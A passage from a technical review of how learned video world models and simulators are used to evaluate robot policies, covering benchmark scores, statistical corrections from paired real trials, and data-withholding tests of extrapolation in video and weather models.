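Learned environments mostly err towards success. A likely reason is that developers usually train them on human demonstrations, in which the gripper nearly always grasps the object. In the PlayWorld experiments, the most common fault of models trained this way was to show a success where the real attempt had failed. Testing only on clips of successful attempts would not have revealed this fault. On those clips, a model trained on six hours of demonstrations had almost the same image error as one trained on six hours of a robot's unsupervised play (LPIPS of 0.084 and 0.082). On missed grasps, the error was 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations and 0.066 for the one trained on play.

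PlayWorld addresses this by recording more failures. A vision-language model uses an image of the table to propose a task, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. PlayWorld deliberately varies the wording of the tasks because odd phrasing makes the policy behave less predictably. The robot can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, during which it bumps, drops and misses things in ways a human demonstrator would avoid.

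PlayWorld also tests the most demanding use of a learned environment, which is training a policy inside it and then running the policy on the robot. Training in PlayWorld improved real success rates by up to 65 percent. In the model trained on demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit failures that the model showed as successes, and its real success rate fell.

*DreamTrue* needs no new recordings because it shifts the end point of a recorded movement, so that the gripper may now close beside the object. No real video of the altered movement exists, but a person can still see that an object should not rise after a missed grasp. The team trained a vision-language model on human labels of such defects and used its scores as rewards for further training. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos in which human raters found an interaction defect fell from 48.12 to 6.25 percent.

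Tu and colleagues use a similar method for HF-WM. When they rewarded physical plausibility alone, the model tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, which break no physical laws, or plausible motion that contradicted the commands. They had to add a second reward for following the commanded movement.

To find out whether fewer defects mean more accurate success rates, the DreamTrue team compared generated outcomes with those of 240 episodes in the RoboTwin simulator. The three tasks were hitting a block with a hammer, handing a block from one arm to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each received the starting images and the full sequence of actions. People then judged whether the task succeeded in each video, without knowing which model had made it. The average success-rate error was 7.08 percentage points for DreamTrue and 12.92 for Ctrl-World. Of the 144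 episodes that failed in the simulator, the judges marked 26 as successes in Ctrl-World's videos and 12 in DreamTrue's.

These two errors come from different models, so they do not show how much the training on altered movements contributed. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in such figures. DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 episodes wrong, but 12 were false successes and 11 were false failures, so its overall success rate was only 0.42 percentage points too high.

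The larger limitation is that the reference, RoboTwin, only approximates real physics, and DreamTrue trained partly on RoboTwin recordings. A model that copies the simulator's mistakes scores better in this test than one that correctly predicts what a real hammer would do. Hammering depends on an impact, the kind of event that the physics engines in GAUGE predicted badly. The experiment did not test whether DreamTrue's success rates match those of a physical robot, with real friction and camera noise, or whether they would still match if the policies had to react to DreamTrue's own images.

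Judges can also mistake failures for successes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checked its automated judge on 48 recordings of a real robot, half of them successes and half failures. The judge was right 87.5 percent of the time, but all six of its errors were failures that it passed as successes, which is a quarter of the failures. With such a judge, weak policies would score too high even in a perfect learned environment.

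### WMBench and its outcome score

Paired trials are expensive, so developers want to know which cheaper measures predict their results. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question so far. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recordings of eight tasks, such as folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a container. About half are human demonstrations, and the rest are attempts by policies, including failures. More than 100 teams entered learned environments in a public challenge based on WMBench.

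From those entries, Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 segments of generated video. These are not separate trials. Between 20 and 30 segments make up one complete closed-loop episode, so the total comes to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Three people rated each episode against the real one on a four-level scale:

| Score | Outcome matches reality | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
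| 2 | Yes | Flawed, for example by distorted objects or impossible collisions |
| 1 | No | Good |
| 0 | No | Collapsed |

The scale amounts to two points for matching the real outcome plus one for flawless video, so a worse predictor can have a higher average score. A model that matches the real outcome half the time, always with flawless video, averages 2.0, while one that matches it 90 percent of the time, always with flawed video, averages 1.8.

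Ma and colleagues then calculated how well automatic measures predicted this score across the challenge entries:

| Measure | What it assesses | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether objects stay the same from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Whether scale, lighting and overlap look right in three dimensions | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Whether the video shows the requested task | 0.84 |
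| Semantic alignment | Whether text descriptions of the real and generated videos match | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | Contact, friction and force, as judged by a general vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Whether textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | Whether the scene stays stable | −0.45 |

They explain the last two with the example of a frozen video, whose background and textures stay perfectly stable although it responds to no commands. HF-WM's motionless scenes show that this can happen, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the benchmark already lowers both measures for videos with little motion. Subject consistency would also be high in a frozen video and gets the same correction, yet it was the best predictor of all. The placement of the cameras may be another reason. Two of the three views come from the robot's wrists,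 where the background changes whenever the arm moves, so a model that follows its commands shows a less stable background than one that doesn't.

A misleading measure can also distort conclusions about how to build a model. Ma and colleagues recommend adding general videos of physical events to the robot data because this raised the average of seven measures from 0.565 to 0.614. The gain came from photometric consistency, which they had found to be misleading. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

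The headline result for the team's own model, GigaWorld-1, is a 14.9 percent improvement over Wan 2.2 in an average of six automatic measures. One of these, semantic alignment, hardly predicts the outcome score, and the average does not measure agreement with real success rates. The team compared success rates separately on four tasks, and GigaWorld-1's were closer to the real ones than those of three challenge entries, which often overestimated success.

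### The trained judge

To avoid having people rate every episode, Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to give the same scores. The model takes 15 to 32 frames from three cameras and produces a score with a short justification. They weighted the score far more heavily than the justification so that the longer text would not dominate training.

The judge matched the human score exactly on 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level of it on 99.2 percent. Ma and colleagues call this near-perfect agreement. Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large errors more, was 0.73, which is good but well short of the maximum of 1.

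A judge that is off by only one level can still mistake a wrong outcome for a right one, or the reverse, because the boundary between them lies between levels 2 and 1. About 11 percent of the judge's scores were off by one level, and the overall figures don't show how many of these crossed that boundary. The score also depends on what happened in reality, which no one can tell from the generated video alone, so the judge can assess this only if its prompt includes the real outcome.

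### Visual quality or faithfulness to actions

Ma and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. From the correlations, they conclude that visual and geometric fidelity best predict how useful a learned environment is. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the outcome score. But in their summary, they say that faithfulness to actions over long rollouts matters most and that short-term visual realism matters less.

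The evidence for the first conclusion is partly circular, because a third of the available points are for visual quality. Circularity cannot explain the whole result, since the other two thirds are for outcomes. General competence may explain much of the rest. The 100 entries vary widely in quality, and the better-trained models probably look better and also predict better, whether or not one causes the other.

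The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect. Ma and colleagues followed six models through 40-second rollouts and measured image quality in each eight-second stretch. Stable Video Diffusion began with a higher PSNR than Cosmos 2.5 (14.05 against 13.65 decibels) but ended with a lower one (6.88 against 12.83). A short test would therefore have picked the model that ended up worse. But PSNR and the other two measures compare images, and the team did not relate the decline to the outcome score or to real success rates. The model with added memory did best over 40 seconds, and its largest lead over the same model without memory was in the first eight.

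The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if visual measures taken over a long rollout partly reflect faithfulness to actions. When a model loses track of the cup after 20 seconds, subject consistency falls, and so does the chance of predicting the right outcome. One of the team's experiments, which fed commands to the same small video model in different ways, supports this. Drawing the commands as an image aligned with the video, instead of leaving them out, raised the accuracy of the arm's path from 0.16 to 0.35. Subject consistency also rose, from 0.56 to 0.86, although the change was not meant to improve appearance.

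By contrast, World-in-World, an earlier closed-loop benchmark, found that visual quality does not reliably correlate with task success, according to *KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmarks define success differently. In WMBench, people judge whether a generated episode matches a real one, and its appearance counts toward the score. World-in-World measures only whether an agent guided by the generated video completes its task, so looking good doesn't help a video if the movements in it don't work. In the robot test by Fan and colleagues, which also turned generated videos into movements, benchmark scores were similarly weakly linked to success.

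Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that such tests usually also depend on an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from the video. If it infers the wrong actions, a good video leads to a failed attempt, which would weaken any correlation between visual quality and success. KineBench instead uses the manufacturer's 3D model of the gripper to track the gripper's position in each frame.

A cleaner experiment would compare learned environments that look equally good but differ in how well they follow commands, and score them only on how well their outcomes agree with real ones. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to use visual measures to discard the worst models before a paired trial, but not to replace the trial.

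## From simulated scores to bounds on real performance

Suppose the cup policy succeeds in 80 percent of its runs in a video model. Even if the model's scores correlated almost perfectly with reality for other policies, the real rate could be well above or below 80 percent, because correlation doesn't measure constant bias. The direction of the bias also varies. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), a video model's success rates correlated at 0.982 with the reference simulator's but were consistently too high. The fine-tuned Wan 2.2 in *PrimeSim* underestimated success rates, and by more as the policies got better. The model in *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) ranked four policies correctly but missed their real success rates by an average of 15.1 percentage points. No standard correction would fit all three models, so a developer needs real trials of the policy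 being evaluated.

### What real trials establish on their own

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of experiments. If a policy succeeds in a share p of n trials, the simplest version is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 10 trials, the margin of error is about ±30 points near a success rate of 50 percent and ±19 points near 90 percent. The formula for this margin fails near 0 and 100 percent. For nine successes in 10 trials, it gives an upper limit of 109 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists its values for 10 trials. Five successes give a range of 24 to 76 percent, nine give 60 to 98 percent, and 10 give 72 to 100 percent.

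Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many trials. When the success rate is near 50 percent, a developer needs about 100 trials for ±10 points and nearly 400 for ±5. Few researchers run that many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Only 39 gave the number of real trials for each task or condition, and the most common number was 10.

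Comparing two policies is harder still, because with 20 trials each, a gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance. Starting both policies from the same positions helps. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap reliably, assuming the policies get different results in 30 percent of pairs. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials further. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with graded ones.

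### Correcting a simulated score

Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. Statisticians introduced it in 2023 for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and software labels the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. It has four steps:

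1. Define the conditions the policy will face, such as the cups, their positions and the lighting, and draw a large random sample of them.
2. Run the policy in the simulator under every sampled condition.
3. Pick a small random subset of the conditions, set them up physically and run the policy on the robot.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. Add the average difference to the average simulated score.

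If f is a simulated score, Y a real one, N the number of simulated runs and n the number of pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the cup policy averages 0.80 over 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired trials, it averages 0.60 on the robot and 0.75 in the simulator. The correction is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. This is higher than the robot's average because the paired conditions seem to have been harder than usual, with a simulated score of 0.75 compared with 0.80 overall. The simulator's bias cancels on average because it enters the two terms with opposite signs.

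The estimate is useful only if it is more precise than the 60 real trials alone. When the simulated and paired runs are separate samples, its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n},$$

compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. With thousands of simulated runs the first term almost vanishes, so there is a gain only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do. The table shows two hypothetical simulators that both produce the averages above.

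| 60 paired trials | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 35 | 27 |
| Success only in the simulator | 10 | 18 |
| Success only on the robot | 1 | 9 |
| Failure in both | 14 | 6 |
| Variance of the real outcomes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Estimate with 95% interval | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.17 |

The 60 real trials alone give 0.60 ± 0.12. Simulator A narrows the interval about as much as 27 more real trials would. Simulator B's outcomes are unrelated to the real ones, and using it widens the interval.

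The agreement that matters here is between simulated and real outcomes on individual trials of one policy. Most paired-trial studies report correlations across policies, and a high correlation does not guarantee agreement on individual trials. A simulator could correctly predict that one policy succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 30 percent without predicting which attempts succeed.

### SureSim

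Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For the simulator, they made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 other objects from an existing library. They tested two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they fine-tuned to put seven objects into a box. Attempts earned partial credit, for example 0.5 for a successful grasp.

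Each analysis used 60 pairs, and the team averaged the results over 100 random selections from their real trials. They calculated 90 percent intervals with a method that is valid for any number of trials.

| Policy and starting positions | Paired correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
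| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of its 60 real scores was an average over five attempts, so the 60 pairs required 300 attempts on the robot. For π0 in four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations. Even 50,000 extra simulations, which the team got by reusing objects, could not reduce the uncertainty in the correction, because that depends on the real trials.

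The two π0 tests differed only in the fourth starting position. Most of the simulator's predictive value apparently came from that position being hard both in reality and in simulation. π0 nearly always succeeded from the other three positions, which left little for the simulator to predict. The average simulated score for those three was still close to the real one, at 0.93 compared with 0.98. A simulator can therefore estimate a policy's success rate closely without reducing the number of real trials needed.

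The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. The team removed library objects that had no real counterpart, but did not draw both sets from one pool. In the four-position test, π0's simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The formula lowers the estimate by almost 5 points, as if that gap were due to chance in the choice of pairs. If the library objects are harder, the lower estimate is wrong for the real objects.

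Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, report a much larger gain with a simulator whose scenes they reconstructed from phone scans. In three sets of 20 real trials, the policy π0.5 had success rates of 55 to 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. After correction with simulated trials, the standard deviation was 2.6 points, and one estimate moved from 55 to 66 percent, close to the 65 percent measured in a larger real test. But in their published counts, the simulated and real outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs. The differences therefore had a variance of about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes, so the standard correction should have made the estimates less stable. With only three estimates to compare, the improvement may well be luck.

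A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated part of the estimate by a weight, which should be near zero when the simulator is uninformative. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied it to self-driving cars, where real and simulated measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, had a correlation above 0.9. At intersections, 138 paired events gave as narrow an interval for that distance as 807 real events alone would have. Badithela and colleagues object that the method has no guarantee for small samples, because it estimates the variance from the same few trials. In their own test, the method's intervals missed the true value more often as more simulations were added.

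Both methods need matched pairs, which are not always available. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the real score from whatever related data exists, including older policies and other robots, and then corrects the network's predictions with real trials. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent.

### Corrections with a learned environment

SureSim uses a conventional physics engine, ManiSkill3, and Badithela and colleagues leave video models to future work. Developers can use any set of paired outcomes to check whether a video model would help. In *DreamTrue*'s comparison with the RoboTwin simulator, for example, the differences between paired outcomes had a variance of about 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the simulator's outcomes. That reduction would be a large gain, but the model received the actions in advance. Some of the agreement also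 reflects differences between the four policies and three tasks, which would not help with a single policy on a single task.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tried a similar correction in closed loop. Their learned environment was a set of five networks that predict the motion of a simulated cheetah and walker, and a physics simulator again stood in for reality. They wanted to find the best of up to 32 policies with few real runs. The model ranked policies well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker.

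For each pair of policies, Ariq and Ahmad took the difference between the policies' scores in the model and added the average difference between the model's errors on the two policies in real runs. They started both policies from the same states, hoping that the model's errors would be similar and largely cancel. But the correlation between the errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker. Ariq and Ahmad attribute this to different policies soon moving the body in different ways, after which the shared starting point no longer matters. Their target, set in advance, was to halve the number of real runs, but the method saved none for the cheetah and about a quarter for the walker.

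Their intervals rarely established which policy was best. With eight real runs per policy, they identified the best one in 13.2 percent of cases for the cheetah and never for the walker. For the walker, with two or four real runs per policy, the method chose better policies than a search that used only real runs, but with eight it chose worse ones. A learned environment thus seems most useful for choosing which policies to try first.

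### Certificates from betting

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no paired data and uses the simulator only to decide how to interpret real trials efficiently. An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), used a similar idea to improve a single estimate but did not give an interval.

To test whether the cup policy's true success rate could be 0.5, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each real trial before it happens. With a stake of λ, the trial multiplies the gambler's money by

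$$1 + \lambda\,(y - 0.5),$$

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true rate is 0.5, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the developer can reject 0.5 with 95 percent confidence. The developer repeats this for every possible rate, and the rates that survive form the interval.

The simulator sets the stake. If it predicts a success rate of m with variance v, the stake against a candidate rate μ is

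$$\lambda = \frac{m-\mu}{v + (m-\mu)^2}.$$

A simulator that predicts 0.9 gives a stake of 1.6 against the candidate 0.5. Each success then multiplies the money by 1.8, and six successes in a row are enough to reject 0.5. A simulator that predicts 0.6 gives a stake of 0.4, and rejecting 0.5 takes 17 successes in a row. If the simulator predicts 0.1, the gambler bets on failure and loses money with every success, so the interval stays wide. The interval is still valid, because the game is fair at the true rate whatever the stake.

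The method therefore assumes nothing about the gap between simulation and reality, whereas a guarantee based on an assumed limit to that gap, as with simulation-gap functions, fails if the limit is wrong. Chen and Weng still assume that the real trials are independent, come from one distribution and have scores within a known range. The developer can stop the trials at any time, such as when the interval is narrow enough. Several simulators can contribute, and those that predict the real results better gain influence over the stakes.

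*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) reports intervals 51.6 percent narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The reduction was only 32 percent with up to 30 trials and 10 percent with up to 10. SureSim was not among the nine methods in this average.

Much of the gain may have come from a better betting rule rather than from simulating the robots. In two of the three physical tests, a wheeled robot located a target and a four-legged robot withstood pushes. Chen and Weng reused recorded results for these tests and had no matching simulator, so they supplied lists of made-up means and variances, and the intervals still narrowed. In the third test, with a humanoid robot, three versions of a real physics simulation did about as well overall as much larger made-up lists. In this method, even a perfect prediction of the average only helps set the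 size of the bets, whereas prediction-powered inference can cancel much of the random variation if a simulator predicts individual trials.

### Untested conditions and rare accidents

Each of these guarantees applies to the policy's average score over the distribution from which the real trials came. In the two π0 tests, for example, the average real score was 0.825 over four starting positions and 0.983 over three of them, which implies a score of about 0.35 in the fourth. An interval based on those three positions could be valid and still badly mislead someone whose kitchen has objects in the fourth. Adding simulated runs from the fourth position would not fix this, because there would be no paired trials there to correct them. Luo and colleagues can train their predictor on data from anywhere, but their estimate is unbiased only if the trials used to correct it come from the conditions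 in which the policy will be used.

Rare accidents are hard to rule out even within the tested conditions. If a policy breaks a cup with probability p per trial, the chance of seeing no breakage in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if no accident happens in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 trials without a breakage, the upper bound is still 5 percent, or one cup in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a breakage, or 500 hours at one trial a minute.

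Simulated trials do little to reduce this number. Suppose no cup breaks in 2,000 simulated runs or in 60 paired trials. Every difference is zero, so the variance formula for prediction-powered inference gives an interval of zero width. But the simulator may be unable to show a cup breaking, and only the 60 real trials provide evidence about that, so the bound is still about 5 percent. Betting has the same limit. The largest allowed stake against a candidate accident rate p multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − p) after each trial without an accident. Reaching $20 therefore takes as many trials as the rule of three requires, however good the simulator is.

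## Withholding part of the world from training

When a video model gets the motion of a heavy cup wrong, it is hard to tell why. The model may have trained on thousands of heavy cups and learned them badly, or on none. Training collections are usually too large to search, so a tester can only guess which scenes are new to the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing a chosen part of the world from the data, training a model from scratch on the rest, and testing it on the part they removed. If that model fails and a second model, trained on as much data but with that part left in, passes the same test, the missing data explains the first model's failure.

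Predicting the withheld part can require interpolation, extrapolation or recombination. Suppose the training videos show cups that weigh 100, 200 and 300 grams. Predicting the motion of a 250-gram cup is interpolation, because its weight lies between weights in the videos. Predicting the motion of a 500-gram cup is extrapolation. If every heavy cup in the videos is red and every light one is blue, predicting the motion of a heavy blue cup is recombination, because the videos show both properties but never together.

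### Balls on a plain background

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested all three with simulated videos of coloured balls in a world 10 units wide. In each video, either a ball moved sideways at constant speed, two balls collided head-on without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed fell under gravity. The balls in the training videos had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second. Those in the withheld videos differed in radius (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0), speed (below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6.0), or both.

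The models received three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the other 29. Software then located each ball by its coloured pixels and calculated its speed from the change in position between frames. The error of a video is

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\big|v^i_t - \hat v^i_t\big|,$$

where N is the number of balls, T is the set of usable frames, v is the speed in the generated video and v̂ is the speed in the simulator. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. Because the software is slightly imprecise, even the simulator's own videos have an error of about 0.01.

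Kang and colleagues trained models with 22.5 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The table compares the smallest and largest combinations of model and dataset. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the collision errors and the remaining figures for uniform motion.

| Motion | Parameters | Training videos | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
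|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 22.5 million | 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 |
| Constant speed | 310 million | 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Collision | 22.5 million | 30,000 | 0.027 | 0.187 |
| Collision | 310 million | 3 million | 0.015 | 0.161 |

More data and larger models brought the error close to the limit of the measurement inside the training range but made little difference outside it. A steady error of 0.427 would misplace the ball by more than a tenth of the scene's width by the end of the video. With 3 million videos of constant motion, larger models had larger out-of-range errors, but this may be chance, because the error varied irregularly across the other combinations.

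### Copying the nearest example

To find out what the models were doing instead of following the law, Kang and colleagues trained two of them only on videos of fast balls. The first model's videos showed balls moving right, and the second's also included mirror images, in which the balls moved left. Both models then received the opening frames of a slow ball moving right. The first made the ball too fast. The second sometimes made it turn round and move left, although no ball in the training videos had changed direction. The team concludes that the models imitate the most similar training video. But "similar" can't just mean closest in velocity, because a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left.

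Further experiments tested which properties decide the match. In one, all the training balls were red and all the squares blue. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it turned red squares into red balls. It did so in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. The team repeated this for other pairs of properties and found that colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

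The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a ball into a square alters only the corners, while recolouring it alters every pixel. When the team replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball over a much larger area, the models no longer always preserved colour. They turned a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring. The ranking is therefore not general across video models, and it may not hold for textured objects in a kitchen. The conflict between properties also matters. When all the training objects were red, the models predicted unusual pairings of size and speed correctly.

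### New combinations

To test recombination, Kang and colleagues used a more complicated simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. They kept 10 combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

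With six combinations in training, they rejected 67 percent of the videos of new combinations. This fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. For familiar combinations, the rate was 2 or 3 percent throughout. They rejected 24 percent of the videos of new combinations from a smaller model trained on all 60, so size helped here as well. The usual image scores barely changed. SSIM on new combinations rose only from 0.943 with six combinations in training to 0.951 with 60.

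This experiment can't separate variety from quantity, because every added combination brought another 100,000 videos. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using models that draw simple shapes. They held the number of training images at about 15,000 and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. The models drew about 40 percent of the unseen pairings correctly when trained on two colours per shape, and all of them when trained on six or more. More images of the same pairings gave no consistent benefit.

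Variety did not help with every task. When the models had to combine a shape with a number of objects, they drew the right shape in only 10 percent of new cases, even after training on three-quarters of the combinations. Most of these images showed touching objects, which the scoring software counted as a single object.

### Building the law into the model

Pretraining on general video did not remove the failure in the one case Kang and colleagues tried. They fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a model trained on internet video, on the balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside, both higher than for a model trained from scratch. This is weak evidence about current models, because coloured balls look nothing like internet video and Stable Video Diffusion is now several years old.

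A different design did much better in the same simulator. The model in *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each frame to a set of coordinates. It calculates the speed and acceleration of these coordinates from the first three frames, then adds them up step by step to get later positions. The neural network has to learn only how the acceleration changes.

Across five kinds of motion, the new model's average position error was 0.044 inside the training range and 0.057 outside it, compared with 0.069 and 0.369 for an ordinary video model. Without the built-in arithmetic, the new model's error outside the range rose to 0.273. These results contradict the claim that models which learn from video can't extrapolate, but they support Kang and colleagues' narrower conclusion that more data and larger networks aren't enough.

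Much of the success comes from human knowledge. For a ball with constant speed or constant acceleration, the arithmetic alone gives the right path at any speed. Collisions are a better test because the balls change speed abruptly. The error after impact rose from 0.063 inside the training range to 0.104 outside it, while the ordinary model's error rose from 0.070 to 0.333. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, used simple objects, and left realistic scenes to future work.

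### Removing the strongest cyclones

The same design works with real-world data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied it to FourCastNet, a learned model that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its own output to predict the next six. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

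Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The team deleted every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-step scale, and a quarter of the data. To separate the effect of losing these cyclones from the effect of having less data, they made a second set of the same size by deleting other snapshots at random. Two more sets lacked strong cyclones in only one region, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all.

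The test consisted of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Models trained on the full data or the randomly reduced set predicted these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones, storms intensified until they approached 988 hectopascals, then almost stopped intensifying and barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 for five days, while almost all forecasts from the other two groups fell below 970.

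These models were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so those results did not reveal the problem. A test of physical laws would not have singled them out either. In a real cyclone, the wind speed and the slope of the pressure field balance each other. Neither these models nor those trained on the full data maintained this balance near the centre, and the difference between the two groups was within the uncertainty.

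### What carried over from other regions

The models trained without strong tropical cyclones had still trained on many storms from higher latitudes with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. An event can therefore be unlike those in the training data even if the values of one variable are similar.

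Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific or the North Atlantic predicted that every test storm in the missing region would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the models trained on all the data.

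*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in newer models. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest 12-hour total in the training data was 33. Five days ahead, the learned models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres. Comparable storms had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the team suspected that the models had learned from those. To test this, they continued GraphCast's training on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

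This shows that what GraphCast learned about distant storms affects its forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated from Dubai's own weather, because the altered data still contained storms of the right kind, but with too little rain, which taught the model that such storms are mild. Removing those storms and training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the team judged it too expensive.

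### Replies from newer weather models

Sun and colleagues expected their 2025 result to apply to other learned weather models because these train in much the same way. Newer models have become better at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, forecast position better for about 90 percent of the storms they could compare in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts intensity better than specialised regional systems.

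These results don't contradict the experiment, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes the same point about its own findings and suggests removing extreme events and retraining to test how much forecasts depend on similar events in the training data.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its model, StormGen, trained without the 96 most extreme rainstorms in the data, including Hurricane Harvey. It then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, and many were longer and more intense than anything in training. But StormGen was given each storm's real initial rainfall and told to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere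 that a storm would become extreme. Producing a storm of the right size is also easier than producing such storms at the right frequency. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) describes a climate model that also generated extremes beyond its training data, but calls for more work before anyone relies on them.

### Gaps, corners and edges

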